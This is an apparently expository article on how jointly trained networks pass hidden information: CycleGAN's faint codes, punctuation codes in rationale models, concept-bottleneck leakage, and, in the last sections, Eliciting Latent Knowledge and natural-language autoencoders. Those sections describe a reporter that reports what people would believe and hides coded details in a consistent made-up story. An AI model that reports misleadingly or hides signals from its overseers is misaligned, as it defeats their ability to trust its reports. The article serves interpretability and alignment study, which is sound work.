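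The researchers found a different symmetry in brain scans. They trained CycleGAN to translate between two types of MRI scan from BRATS2015, a collection of images of brain tumours, and suspected that a mirrored scan would look about as plausible as the original. When they mirrored the trained network's outputs, the loss rose only from 0.83 to 1.01, but the similarity to the true scans, measured as a signal-to-noise ratio, fell from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels for one direction of translation and from 26.2 to 15.6 for the other. The first fall, of 8.4 decibels, means roughly seven times the squared error.

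These networks had not learned to mirror the scans, but the experiment shows that the loss would hardly have risen if they had, even though a doctor would then have looked for the tumour on the wrong side. The scan networks had skip connections, which carry fine detail from the input directly to later layers, whereas the networks in the digits experiment had none between encoder and decoder. Moriakov and colleagues suggest that architecture strongly influences whether networks learn such rearrangements.

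### What the identity loss repairs

The *identity loss*, which Zhu and colleagues added to discourage colour changes, applies each translator to images already in its target style and penalises any change:

$$\alpha \left( \mathbb{E}_y \|F(y) - y\| + \mathbb{E}_x \|G(x) - x\| \right)$$

Moriakov and colleagues analysed a different version, which penalises each translator for changing the images it is meant to translate:

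$$\alpha \left( \mathbb{E}_x \|F(x) - x\| + \mathbb{E}_y \|G(y) - y\| \right)$$

Either version can break ties between exact solutions. In the digits experiment, where both collections are the same, the two versions coincide. The term would be zero only for translators that leave every image alone, so it would single out the intended solution. In general the effect is weaker. For their own version, Moriakov and colleagues bounded the loss after a rearrangement:

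$$L_{\text{ext}}(F \circ \varphi,\, \varphi^{-1} \circ G) \le \max(C, 1)\, L_{\text{ext}}(F, G) + 2\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_x \|\varphi(x) - x\|$$

$L_{\text{ext}}$ is the CycleGAN loss with this second version of the identity term, and $C$ is the largest factor by which $\varphi^{-1}$ can stretch the difference between two images. If $\varphi$ stretches little and moves each image only slightly, it adds little to the loss. The bound is only an upper limit on the increase, so it doesn't guarantee that larger rearrangements add much.

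This version is also hard to use when the two collections look very different, because the intended translators then have to change their inputs a great deal and so have a high identity loss. Designers have to choose a small $\alpha$, which leaves the term with little influence. For this reason, Moriakov and colleagues advise against using CycleGAN to translate between substantially different kinds of image in critical tasks such as medical imaging.

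On the brain scans, adding an identity loss with a weight of 10 gave the mirrored outputs a clearly worse loss, 2.31 against 0.46, but the translation hardly improved. Its similarity to the true scans rose by about one decibel, and weights of 20 and 40 brought no steady further gain. Zhu and colleagues' version also doesn't act directly on hidden information, because it applies $F$ to real maps, whereas the hidden signal appears when $F$ receives a photograph.

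Matched examples provide information that the identity loss lacks. In the two-weight composition, knowing that an input of 2 should give an output of 2 excludes $a = -1$. Any input except 0 would separate the two solutions, and a random draw from a bell curve has no chance of being exactly 0. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) extended this reasoning to images and proved that one matched pair can be enough.

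Their proof assumes that each input feature affects only some of the output features, in a pattern that identifies it. They then look for the translator with the fewest such influences. This leaves only solutions that reorder the features or transform each one separately, and matching the distributions reduces these to a finite number. A randomly chosen pair then excludes all the wrong ones with probability one. In practice, they found that up to ten pairs usually give sensible results for images of 128 by 128 pixels. But the proof also assumes that the correct translation is reversible, which isn't true of drawing a map from a photograph.

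### When no honest translation can be reversed

A collection's *entropy* $H$ is the average number of bits it takes to specify one of its members. If $F$ always gives the same map for the same photograph, the information about the photograph that the map lacks is

$$H(x \mid Fx) = H(x) - H(Fx)$$

$G$ can restore every photograph only if each map contains all the information needed to identify its photograph. Chu and colleagues describe the mismatch in information as a difference in entropy between photographs and maps. If 1,024 equally common photographs correspond to the same street map, the streets lack the ten bits needed to tell them apart. A network that always restores the right photograph must get those bits from something other than the streets.

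The missing information increases the loss. Suppose roofs are equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), and a map without hidden information shows both as the same grey. Whatever shade $G$ outputs, its average absolute error is at least 0.5. If $F$ marks white roofs with a change that $G$ can detect, the error falls to zero. The total loss is then lower with the shortcut, unless the mark increases the adversarial term by more than it reduces the cycle term.

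This seems to conflict with *Theoretical Insights into CycleGAN* (Sun, Shen and Feng, 2024), which shows that the lowest possible CycleGAN loss is zero. The proof assumes that both distributions are continuous and fill the same number of dimensions, so even a map with a few flat colours varies slightly in every pixel. A number with unlimited precision can hold unlimited information, so a perfectly reversible translation can store the roofs in that variation. If real maps contain faint scanning noise, $F$ could even replace it with a coded signal that has the same statistics, which a perfect discriminator couldn't detect. Sun and colleagues also estimate how far a trained network's loss is from zero on new images, but a small gap doesn't show which of the many low-loss translations the network has learned.

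### Room for 39 kilobytes

Unlimited precision isn't necessary. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has three values per pixel, or 196,608 in all. If $F$ can shift each value by −1, 0 or +1 brightness level, the number of different patterns is $3^{196{,}608}$, and choosing one of them conveys

$$196{,}608 \times \log_2 3 \approx 312{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

This is about 39 kilobytes, a fifth of the uncompressed image and often more than a JPEG of the same dimensions needs. Even if $F$ changed only one value in a hundred, and only by one level, the choice of which values to change and in which direction could convey about 2.2 kilobytes, which would be plenty to encode a pattern of dots on a roof.

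The calculation gives an upper limit on what CycleGAN can store and doesn't measure what it does store. It assumes that nothing alters the image between $F$ and $G$, and that the networks can learn an efficient code. Values at pure black or white can shift in only one direction, which lowers the figure slightly. During training, however, there is even more room, because $F$ usually passes its output to $G$ without rounding it to whole brightness levels.

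### Which variant of Goodhart's law fits?

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation that makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and describe four ways this can happen. For CycleGAN, the goal is a map that shows the place correctly, and the proxy is a low reconstruction error.

The *regressional* variant requires only an imperfect measurement. If the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, choosing the highest scores also favours cases where the noise happened to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. This variant doesn't fit CycleGAN well, because the hidden code appeared with nearly every aerial photograph that Chu and colleagues tried, which is too consistent to be luck.

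In the *extremal* variant, optimisation moves the system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. This describes part of what happened. If people drew the maps and other people painted photographs from them, an accurate painting would be good evidence of an informative map, because people can't write or read differences of one brightness level. Networks can do both, and training on the reconstruction error leads them to do so, which means an accurate reconstruction is no longer good evidence of an informative map.

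The *causal* variant arises when someone acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its link with the goal. In its simplest form, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, a teacher raises the grades without teaching the students anything. In CycleGAN, $G$ can reconstruct the photograph from the faint signal, so training can lower the reconstruction error while the visible streets stay wrong. This variant fits CycleGAN best of the four, because the noise tests showed that $G$ relied mostly on the faint signal and very little on the visible map.

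The *adversarial* variant involves another agent with its own goals. Chu and colleagues call CycleGAN's training an adversarial attack, but only in the technical sense that it produces adversarial examples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a scorer, uses the term for models that actively manipulate their score, and judges the models it studied too weak to do this. CycleGAN's translators are certainly too weak as well.

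### Is an indifferent loss a case of Goodhart's law?

The permuted digits are harder to classify under Goodhart's law than the hidden roofs. Training minimised a loss that should have indicated a good translation, but the translation was wrong. This fits the popular version of the law, in which a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. A real statistical relationship also fails when the loss reaches zero. Among all possible networks, a lower loss is evidence of a better translation, since a network that outputs random specks has a high loss and is certainly wrong, but at zero the loss no longer provides that evidence.

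But Goodhart wrote about a regularity that collapses under pressure, and the exact solutions never had one. Three million permutations of the digits have the same loss as the right answer, and training longer doesn't make a wrong one more likely. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, makes a similar objection to the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. It argues that a proxy that was always imperfect and gets no worse under selection hasn't stopped being a good measure. It suggests keeping the term for failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect proxy, which would exclude the permuted digits.

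Underspecification, in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, better describes the problem with the digits. It also points to the right remedy, because a few matched examples could settle which digit is which, while a better optimiser could not. With the maps, better optimisation makes the problem worse, and Goodhart's law fits well.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) instead separates misspecification, where the objective differs from what the developer wanted, from the errors that training adds because networks, data and computing power are limited. It uses "underspecified" for what a finite sample leaves open. The theorem of Moriakov and colleagues concerns complete distributions, so CycleGAN's ties would remain even with unlimited unpaired images. Under this scheme, they therefore count as misspecification.

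Maier and colleagues also argue that developers should by default expect any gap between objective and intention to cause failure under strong optimisation. An exact tie in loss between intended and unintended solutions is an exception, but a fragile one. Once the rest of the loss is close to zero, even a tiny term that differs between the tied solutions determines which one training favours. An underspecified loss can therefore become a case of Goodhart's law.

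### How training reaches the hidden code

Gradient descent on the two-weight loss tends towards a balanced pair, so the faint code needs another explanation. Let $x$ now be a detail that a correct map omits, such as the colour of a roof. The intended $z$ is zero, and a penalty $\lambda z^2$ stands in for the discriminator:

$$L = (ab - 1)^2 x^2 + \lambda a^2 x^2$$

At $a = b = 0$ the map is honest, $g$ ignores the detail, and the gradient is exactly zero. But this point is a saddle, like a mountain pass that rises in one direction and falls in another. For small $a$ and $b$, each training step changes the weights in proportion to

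$$\Delta a \propto b - \lambda a, \qquad \Delta b \propto a$$

When $z$ contains a trace of the detail, training raises $b$, and a larger $b$ leads training to raise $a$. The two grow together exponentially from almost any starting point. A larger $\lambda$ slows this growth but can't stop it as long as $z$ reaches $g$ undisturbed. Random starting weights nearly always leave some trace, so training moves away from the honest map.

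When $ab$ gets close to 1, the reconstruction is nearly perfect and the penalty makes up most of the loss. Training then shrinks $a$ and raises $b$ to compensate, which makes the signal fainter and $g$ more sensitive. This fits Chu and colleagues' observation that $G$ became easier to attack during training. This last stage is slow in the two-weight model. With very small steps, $b$ eventually grows with the fourth root of training time, so making it ten times larger takes about ten thousand times as long. A real discriminator isn't a smooth penalty and may not detect very faint signals, in which case nothing would push the signal to become fainter.

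Experiments also suggest which pairing training tends to find when several have zero loss. De Bézenac and colleagues found that CycleGAN tends towards translations that change the images little. In one test, the first collection had zeros on the left and ones on the right, and the second had zeros on the right and ones on the left. A translator can either change each digit in place or move it to the other side. CycleGAN changed the digit in 99.9% of cases and never moved it.

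The starting weights explain part of this preference. CycleGAN's translators contain residual layers, which add a correction to their input, and small starting weights make these corrections small at first. On a simple task with points in a plane, de Bézenac and colleagues found that CycleGAN recovered the right pairing when the starting weights had a scale of 0.01, but not when they had a scale of 1. Whether the preference leads to the right pairing also depends on the task. CycleGAN found the right pairing when the second set of points was a shifted copy of the first, but not when the copy was also rotated.

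*The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings* (2017) proposes instead that the simplest function that matches the two distributions is usually the intended one. De Bézenac and colleagues object that simplicity can't account for what a particular task requires. Their digit test supports them, because it used the same two collections of images for two tasks with different right answers, and a rule based only on the images must fail at one of them.

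The disordered lines that Lu and colleagues found seem to contradict a consistent preference for small changes. A possible explanation is that two thin lines that don't overlap differ in the same number of pixels however far apart they are. A preference for changing few pixels would then have little effect, and the random starting weights would determine the result.

None of these experiments tested for hidden signals, but the preference for small changes suggests where such signals might begin. If a translator starts out nearly copying its input, its output contains traces of the photograph from the first step. Training then removes the traces the discriminator can detect, and the cycle term strengthens any remaining ones that $G$ can use. This would also explain the result with the two actors, because the traces are present at the start whether or not a correct translation needs them. Researchers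 could test this by training CycleGAN with and without skip connections, at several scales of initial weights, and comparing how sensitive the reconstructions are to noise.

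## Do networks that select evidence or name concepts also pass hidden information?

People who used CycleGAN wanted the pictures it produced. In two other kinds of composition, people want the intermediate output because it should show what a prediction is based on. In one, a network selects a few words or pixels and a second network makes a prediction from those alone. In the other, a network scores a list of named concepts, such as "increased tremors", and a second network predicts a label, such as Parkinson's disease, from the scores. If hidden information passes between the networks, the explanation can be wrong even when the prediction is right.

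### Predicting from a few selected words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, proposed the selecting design for text. A *selector* $f$ receives a review $x$ and outputs a mask $m$, with $m_t = 1$ if it keeps word $t$ and $m_t = 0$ if it drops it. A *predictor* $g$ receives only the kept words, the *rationale*, and predicts the reviewer's rating $y$. Both train on the same loss:

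$$L = \big(g(m \odot x) - y\big)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t m_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |m_t - m_{t-1}|$$

Here $m \odot x$ is the review without the dropped words. The $\lambda_1$ term penalises every kept word, and the $\lambda_2$ term penalises every switch between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words. The selector trains without labels showing which words to keep. Because its choices are yes or no, it learns by trial and error, like a network that outputs text.

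The researchers tested the design on beer reviews that rate appearance, smell and palate separately. In about 1,000 of the reviews, people had marked which sentences covered each aspect. When the selector kept 14% of the words to predict the appearance rating, 96% of the words it kept came from the right sentences. The figure was 95% for smell and 80% for palate. A network that weights words by importance scored 81%, 88% and 65% on the same three aspects. Joint training can therefore produce a selector that finds roughly the right part of a text. But the test counts any word from the right sentence as correct, even if the word has nothing to do with the beer.

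### A code made of punctuation

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the two networks can learn a shared code instead. Suppose every review contains a comma and a full stop. The selector keeps one full stop from each positive review and one comma from each negative review. The predictor outputs "positive" for a full stop and "negative" for a comma, and is always right.

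The punctuation in the original reviews carries no information about the rating, because every review has both marks. The selector creates the correlation:

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{review contains a full stop}) = 0.5$$
$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{selector kept a full stop}) = 1$$

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that this can happen even if the data contain no misleading correlations, so cleaning the data will not prevent it.

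The loss is often lower for the code than for real evidence. Selecting a single comma in the middle of a review adds a penalty of $\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$, while selecting the phrase "lovely clear golden colour" adds $4\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$. If both allow a perfect prediction, the loss is $3\lambda_1$ lower with the comma. Selecting one meaningful word, such as "lovely", would add the same penalty as the comma, but only some reviews contain a single word that determines the rating. The length penalty is meant to make rationales easy to read, but here it pushes training towards a rationale that means nothing to a reader.

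A stricter limit on the length of the selected text doesn't prevent the network from passing hidden information. The beer reviews average 145 words, so the choice of a single word can convey up to $\log_2 145 \approx 7.2$ bits, and distinguishing positive from negative takes only one bit.

The code also undermines a guarantee that attracts people to the design, described by Liu and colleagues, that words outside the rationale cannot contribute to the prediction. The predictor never receives those words, but the selector has processed the whole review, and any word in it may have affected which punctuation mark the selector kept.

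### What trained selectors keep

Yu and colleagues call this failure *degeneration* and found signs of it in the design of Lei and colleagues. They limited the selector to about 20% of the words, in at most three pieces, and trained it on short passages about a beer's appearance. The selector tended to keep colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most of these passages begin with the colour, so the networks could use some colours to signal a positive rating and others a negative one. The predictor was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a network that received the full text, so any such code didn't carry over well to new reviews. The evidence is only suggestive, because reviewers may really prefer some colours.

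In another, more convincing experiment, Yu and colleagues had a separate network guess the rating from the full passage and gave that guess to the selector as an extra input. The predictor's accuracy rose to 87.0%, almost equal to the 87.1% of a network with the full text. They then trained a further network on the words the selector had left out, and it reached 85.8%, compared with 83.1% for the words left over from a random selection. The selector had therefore removed less of the evidence than a random selection would, yet the predictor was almost as accurate as a network with the full text. The most likely explanation is that the selection encoded the guess.

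Liu and colleagues investigated how such a code might begin. They trained a selector only to keep about 10% of each review, without rewarding it for accurate predictions, and then trained a predictor on the selected words. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on its training reviews. A network trained on full reviews reached only about 58% when given the same words, so those words contained little sentiment. The predictor did poorly on reviews outside the training data.

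The predictor had fitted chance patterns in the training reviews. These patterns weren't a code, because nothing had trained the selector to convey the rating. In joint training, though, the selector would learn to produce more of whatever the predictor responds to, just as CycleGAN's training strengthens faint traces in a map. Liu and colleagues show one positive review from which a jointly trained selector kept only a full stop, though they admit they picked the example for effect.

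Their results on hotel reviews show that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of rationales. Lei and colleagues' design predicted the rating for service correctly 97.5% of the time, but its rationales scored only 33.5 out of 100 for overlap with the words people had marked as relevant. Low overlap can occur without codes or chance patterns, because guests who liked the service probably liked other things too, and sentences about those also predict the rating. However, when Liu and colleagues added an opponent that searches for meaningless patterns the predictor responds to, the overlap rose to 47.1 while the accuracy hardly changed. Codes or chance patterns therefore probably caused some of the low overlap.

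### One pixel for each digit

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, tested L2X, an explanation method that trains a selector and a predictor together, on the MNIST handwritten digits. When the selector could keep only one of an image's 784 pixels, the predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits. The selector can convey the digit through the pixel's position by keeping a pixel in a different place for each digit, since the brightness of one pixel isn't enough to distinguish all ten. A choice among 784 positions can convey 9.6 bits, and identifying a digit takes 3.3.

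Jethani and colleagues proved that such codes are optimal under a loss that penalises every selected feature. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. The selector itself classifies the input and signals the class by its choice of feature, so selecting more features would add to the penalty without improving the prediction. It can also signal one class by selecting nothing. In another jointly trained system, the researchers found that the selector kept few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7.

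Codes can also hide part of the reasoning behind a real selection. For example, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk. The selector can use the test to choose the better image, then leave the test out of its selection. The predictor can infer the test result from which image it receives, so the explanation omits the test even though it mattered for every patient. In artificial data with a feature of this kind, jointly trained selectors included that feature in only 24% to 62% of cases.

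Training a new predictor on the selections doesn't expose a code, because the new predictor learns the code too. Jethani and colleagues instead trained an evaluator on random selections, which kept each pixel with a probability of one half regardless of the image. When given only the single pixel that L2X selected from each image, the evaluator identified 11.4% of the digits, about what guessing would achieve. A single pixel was an unusual input for this evaluator, so the figure may understate what the pixel reveals, but no fair test could bring it near 96%. In detecting enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75% to 54%, again close to guessing.

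The researchers' own method, REAL-X, applies the same idea to training. Its predictor learns only from random selections, which contain no code, and the selector then has to find pixels that are useful to that predictor. REAL-X identified 93.8% of the digits, and the evaluator identified 86.7% from the same selections. A network that received whole images identified 97.8%. The remaining gap between REAL-X and the evaluator may arise because the selector can still exploit its own predictor's mistakes. Two radiologists ranked the explanations of four methods on 50 X-rays and put REAL-X first almost every time.

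### Hiding information in a concept score

A *concept bottleneck model* has a concept predictor $f$, which gives each named concept a score between 0 and 1, and a label predictor $g$, which receives only the scores. Each training example includes its true concepts $c$ and its label $y$. The scores have to match the true concepts, which rules out a code as crude as the punctuation marks, but the decimal places of a score can still carry other information. Researchers call this *leakage*.

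Suppose a model has to identify birds, and two equally common species both have brown wings and match on every other concept in the list. If the concept predictor gives "brown wings" a score of 0.93 for one species and 0.91 for the other, the label predictor can use the difference to tell them apart, even though a person would take both scores to mean yes.

Passing information this way adds very little to the loss. Suppose the penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the score or probability given to the correct answer, and the concept penalty has a weight of 0.1. Lowering the score from 0.93 to 0.91 for half the birds adds about 0.011 to the average concept penalty and therefore about 0.001 to the loss. The difference in scores lets the label predictor distinguish the two species instead of guessing between them, so the label penalty can fall from $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to nearly zero. The label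 predictor has to be very sensitive to a change of 0.02, but the loss doesn't penalise sensitivity.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, measured leakage in an artificial task. The label was positive if at least two of three independent random numbers were positive, and the list of concepts covered the signs of only the first two. If those signs agree, they settle the label, and otherwise the third number decides. An honest model therefore can't exceed 75% accuracy. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the sign of the missing number with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 means no information.)

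### Joint, sequential and independent training

Engineers can train the two parts of a concept bottleneck model in three ways. With $\ell$ as the penalty, joint training minimises

$$\sum \big[\ell(g(f(x)), y) + \lambda\, \ell(f(x), c)\big]$$

over both networks at once. Sequential training first fits $f$ to the concepts by minimising $\sum \ell(f(x), c)$, then freezes it and fits $g$ to its scores by minimising $\sum \ell(g(f(x)), y)$. Independent training fits $f$ in the same way, but fits $g$ to the true concepts, by minimising $\sum \ell(g(c), y)$.

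In joint training, the gradient from the label moves information about the label into the scores, and $g$ learns to use it. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that leakage also occurs in sequential training, which removes that gradient. They took handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a concept predictor to score "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so they could not help to separate odd digits from even ones. But a label predictor trained on the scores was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

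The scores contained this information because each one reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Images with different shapes lie at different distances, even when all are on the "no" side. The scores therefore preserve some of the arrangement of the images, and $g$ can learn which distances go with odd digits.

In independent training, $g$ receives only exact zeros and ones, so it can't learn to use the difference between a score of 0.91 and one of 0.93. When the model is in use, the output of $g$ may still shift a little with such differences, but training hasn't fitted that shift to the label. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the shift and leaves one bit per concept.

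The drop in accuracy can be large. The right-hand column below gives the results of networks trained on true concepts, as $g$ is in independent training. Mahinpei and colleagues also tested these networks on true concepts. A complete independent model would probably do somewhat worse, because its concept predictor makes mistakes.

| Task | No concepts | Label predictor trained on scores | Label predictor trained on true concepts |
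|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three numbers positive, one concept missing (AUC) | 0.99 | 0.999 (joint) | 0.875 |
| Points in a plane, three concepts (accuracy) | 99.3% | 95.9% (sequential) | 74.5% |
| Odd or even digits, 100 random concepts (accuracy) | 99% | 92.4% (sequential) | 78.3% |

Much of the advantage in the middle column comes from leakage, so the named concepts never accounted for the accuracy lost in the right-hand column. The size of the leak also depends on engineering choices. In the task with points in a plane, the accuracy of sequential training fell from 95.9% to 89.5% when the researchers restricted the concept scores to between 0 and 1.

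Other experiments support rounding the scores. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used data whose concepts carried no information about the label. The models still reached a high accuracy with ordinary scores, but accuracy fell to about 50% with rounded ones. The last row of the table shows a limit to rounding, however. Its concepts were random dividing lines through the space of images, with no meaning to a person. Even so, 100 true yes-or-no answers were enough to identify 78% of the digits as odd or even, because a long list of answers can locate an image quite precisely, whatever the concepts are called.

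Leakage also interferes with corrections. These models are attractive partly because a doctor can overwrite a wrong concept score and get a better prediction. If the score also carries hidden information, overwriting it erases that information, and the prediction may get worse. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) report in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training the label predictor on scores instead of true concepts improves its predictions but makes the concepts less accurate and corrections less useful.

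### Measuring leakage

Good accuracy on labels and concepts doesn't rule out leakage, so researchers have proposed separate measures. In terms of entropy, the leaked information about the label is

$$H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid c, \hat{c})$$

where $\hat{c}$ stands for the predicted scores. This is how much the scores reduce the uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows the true concepts. For the two species of bird, it is one bit. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested a measure of this kind on artificial data. It followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on which classifier they used to estimate the information.

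*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage by comparing how well learned and true concepts predict the label. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label and starts with the weakest. This makes leakage easier to spot, because an irrelevant concept can help predict the label only if it carries leaked information. The score averages the gaps in favour of the learned concepts, so it is zero if they never predict better than the true ones.

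*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied two measures of leakage to four designs. The first compares how much information each predicted concept carries about the label with how much the concept's true value carries. The second makes the same comparison for the information that concepts carry about each other. On the first measure, an ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, scored 0.098. This agrees with *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which argues that such richer representations tend to amplify leakage. The comparison used only one random seed, so small differences between designs are weak evidence.

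A fourth design, ECBM, had a leakage score of only 0.002, but this is because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore a good sign only if the prediction depends on the concepts.

### Are some concepts simply missing?

Some researchers see leakage as a sign that the list of concepts is incomplete, and one 2026 paper is titled *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. The two species of bird, for example, must differ in some visible way for a network to tell them apart, and a better list would name that difference. Havasi and colleagues list an insufficient set of concepts as one cause of leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage as a diagnostic. If a label predictor does much better with scores than with yes-or-no concepts, the designers should revise the list.

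The loss partly supports this view. Leakage lowers the loss when a concept is missing, because the hidden information improves the prediction, but not when the true concepts already determine the label. However, Mahinpei and colleagues also trained a model on the signs of all three numbers, and each score still predicted the other two signs with an AUC of around 0.65. This was lower than the 0.75 for the missing sign, but information still leaked even though the task didn't require it, as with CycleGAN's two actors. The leakage may arise simply because a network's confidence about one concept depends on the whole input.

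Leakage also doesn't reveal which concept is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues left the third sign off the list but gave the model a spare score with no assigned meaning. The jointly trained model didn't reliably use the spare score for that sign. Across repeated runs, the spare score's AUC for the missing sign averaged 0.4 and varied widely, while the two named scores continued to leak. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend that people who know the field help choose and refine the concepts.

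## Can a network be trained to report truthfully what another network represents?

A concept bottleneck model can leak information even when its designers know the true concepts for every training example. Often nobody knows them. A large network may represent facts that no person can check, and people would like a second network, a *reporter*, to put those facts into words. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained why a reporter that answers every checkable question correctly may still be wrong about questions nobody can check. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, trained networks that describe another network's internal state in English. Researchers have since been testing how much of the resulting text is true.

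### Two reporters with the same loss

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that guards a diamond. A *predictor* receives the start of a camera recording and a plan for the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will record next. A search procedure then picks plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The predicted video would look perfect, but the predictor can only get it right by taking the screen into account, so its internal state should contain the fact that someone tampered with the camera.

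The reporter receives this internal state and a question, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train it on easy cases, where they are confident of the answer, and hope it will answer correctly on hard ones. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and converts it into an answer. A *human simulator* extracts only the video and the plan from the state, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

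In the easy cases, people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only when the screen misleads people. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. But if people mislabel even one training example, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and the direct translator doesn't, so the human simulator has the lower loss.

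Christiano and colleagues tried adding penalties that would favour a translator over a human simulator, and looked for a case that would defeat each one. A penalty on complexity favours the translator only if looking things up in the predictor's state is simpler than modelling human reasoning. This may be true when the predictor's concepts are close to ours, but translation gets harder the more they differ, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, finding the diamond in its state could take more machinery than imitating a person.

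Another idea is to penalise reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's computation, since the predicted video comes last. This fails if the thief first makes sure the camera will show the diamond whatever happens, and only then decides whether to steal it. In that case, the predictor's state determines what people will believe before it determines what is true, so the penalty favours a reporter that reports what people will believe, even when it is false.

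These are worst-case arguments, in which a proposal fails if any conceivable predictor defeats it. They show that a training method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often real reporters would imitate people. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

### Rewarding reports that help a second network

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which published the report, offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. According to its *ELK prize results*, many entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers are useful to another network. A human simulator passes on only what a person could infer from the video, so a network that needs more information than that should benefit more from a direct translator.

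In the most common version, the other network reconstructs the predictor's *activations*, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, from the reporter's answers. If $s$ stands for the activations, $R(s)$ for the answers and $\hat{s}$ for the reconstruction, the added loss term is something like $\|\hat{s}(R(s)) - s\|^2$. This is an autoencoder whose intermediate representation is English, and a code hidden in the English can lower its loss, as one did for CycleGAN.

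The simplest code uses phrasing. The reporter can word a correct answer in many ways, and its choice of wording can carry information about $s$. The reporter can also encode information in its answers to questions whose answers people don't know. If the true answer to such a question is "yes" 95% of the time, an honest answer conveys about 0.29 bits on average, while a code that uses "yes" and "no" equally often conveys a full bit. The second network can therefore reconstruct more from coded answers than from honest ones.

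Entrants proposed stripping the answers of everything but their meaning, and checking that answers to different questions agree. The Alignment Research Center describes a counterexample that is harder for these proposals to handle, in which the reporter produces a consistent, made-up story that fits the video and encodes information in the details the video leaves open. Designers could avoid asking about some of these details, such as, in an extreme case, what is happening on the dark side of the moon. But the video often also leaves open whether someone tampered with the camera, which is what people most want to know. The counterexample assumes that a network could learn such a code efficiently, which the organisation considers a substantial extra assumption.

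### How a natural language autoencoder works

Four years later, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presented a composition much like the one the entrants had proposed. One network describes an activation in free text, and another has to recover the activation from the description. The method uses no questions or labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that Chalnev independently reached a closely related design.

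Training starts with three copies of the same language model. The *target* stays frozen and processes ordinary text, which yields an activation $h$ at a chosen layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through. The *activation verbalizer* (AV) receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with $h$ inserted in place of one of the words, and outputs a text $z$, the *explanation*. The *activation reconstructor* (AR) has only the layers up to the chosen one. It receives the explanation and outputs an estimate of $h$. Both networks train to reduce the average squared error:

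$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)} \left[ \| h - AR(z) \|^2 \right]$$

Because the intermediate output is text, the two networks are updated differently. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activation $h$ from the explanation $z$. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with $-\|h - AR(z)\|^2$ as the reward for each explanation. In the versions for models with public weights, training compares several explanations of the same activation. The reconstructor stays fixed while scoring explanations within a step but changes slightly between steps, so the two networks can still adapt to each other over many steps.

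The researchers report quality as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}_h \| h - \bar{h} \|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1. For example, if guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

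### Why the explanations are readable at all

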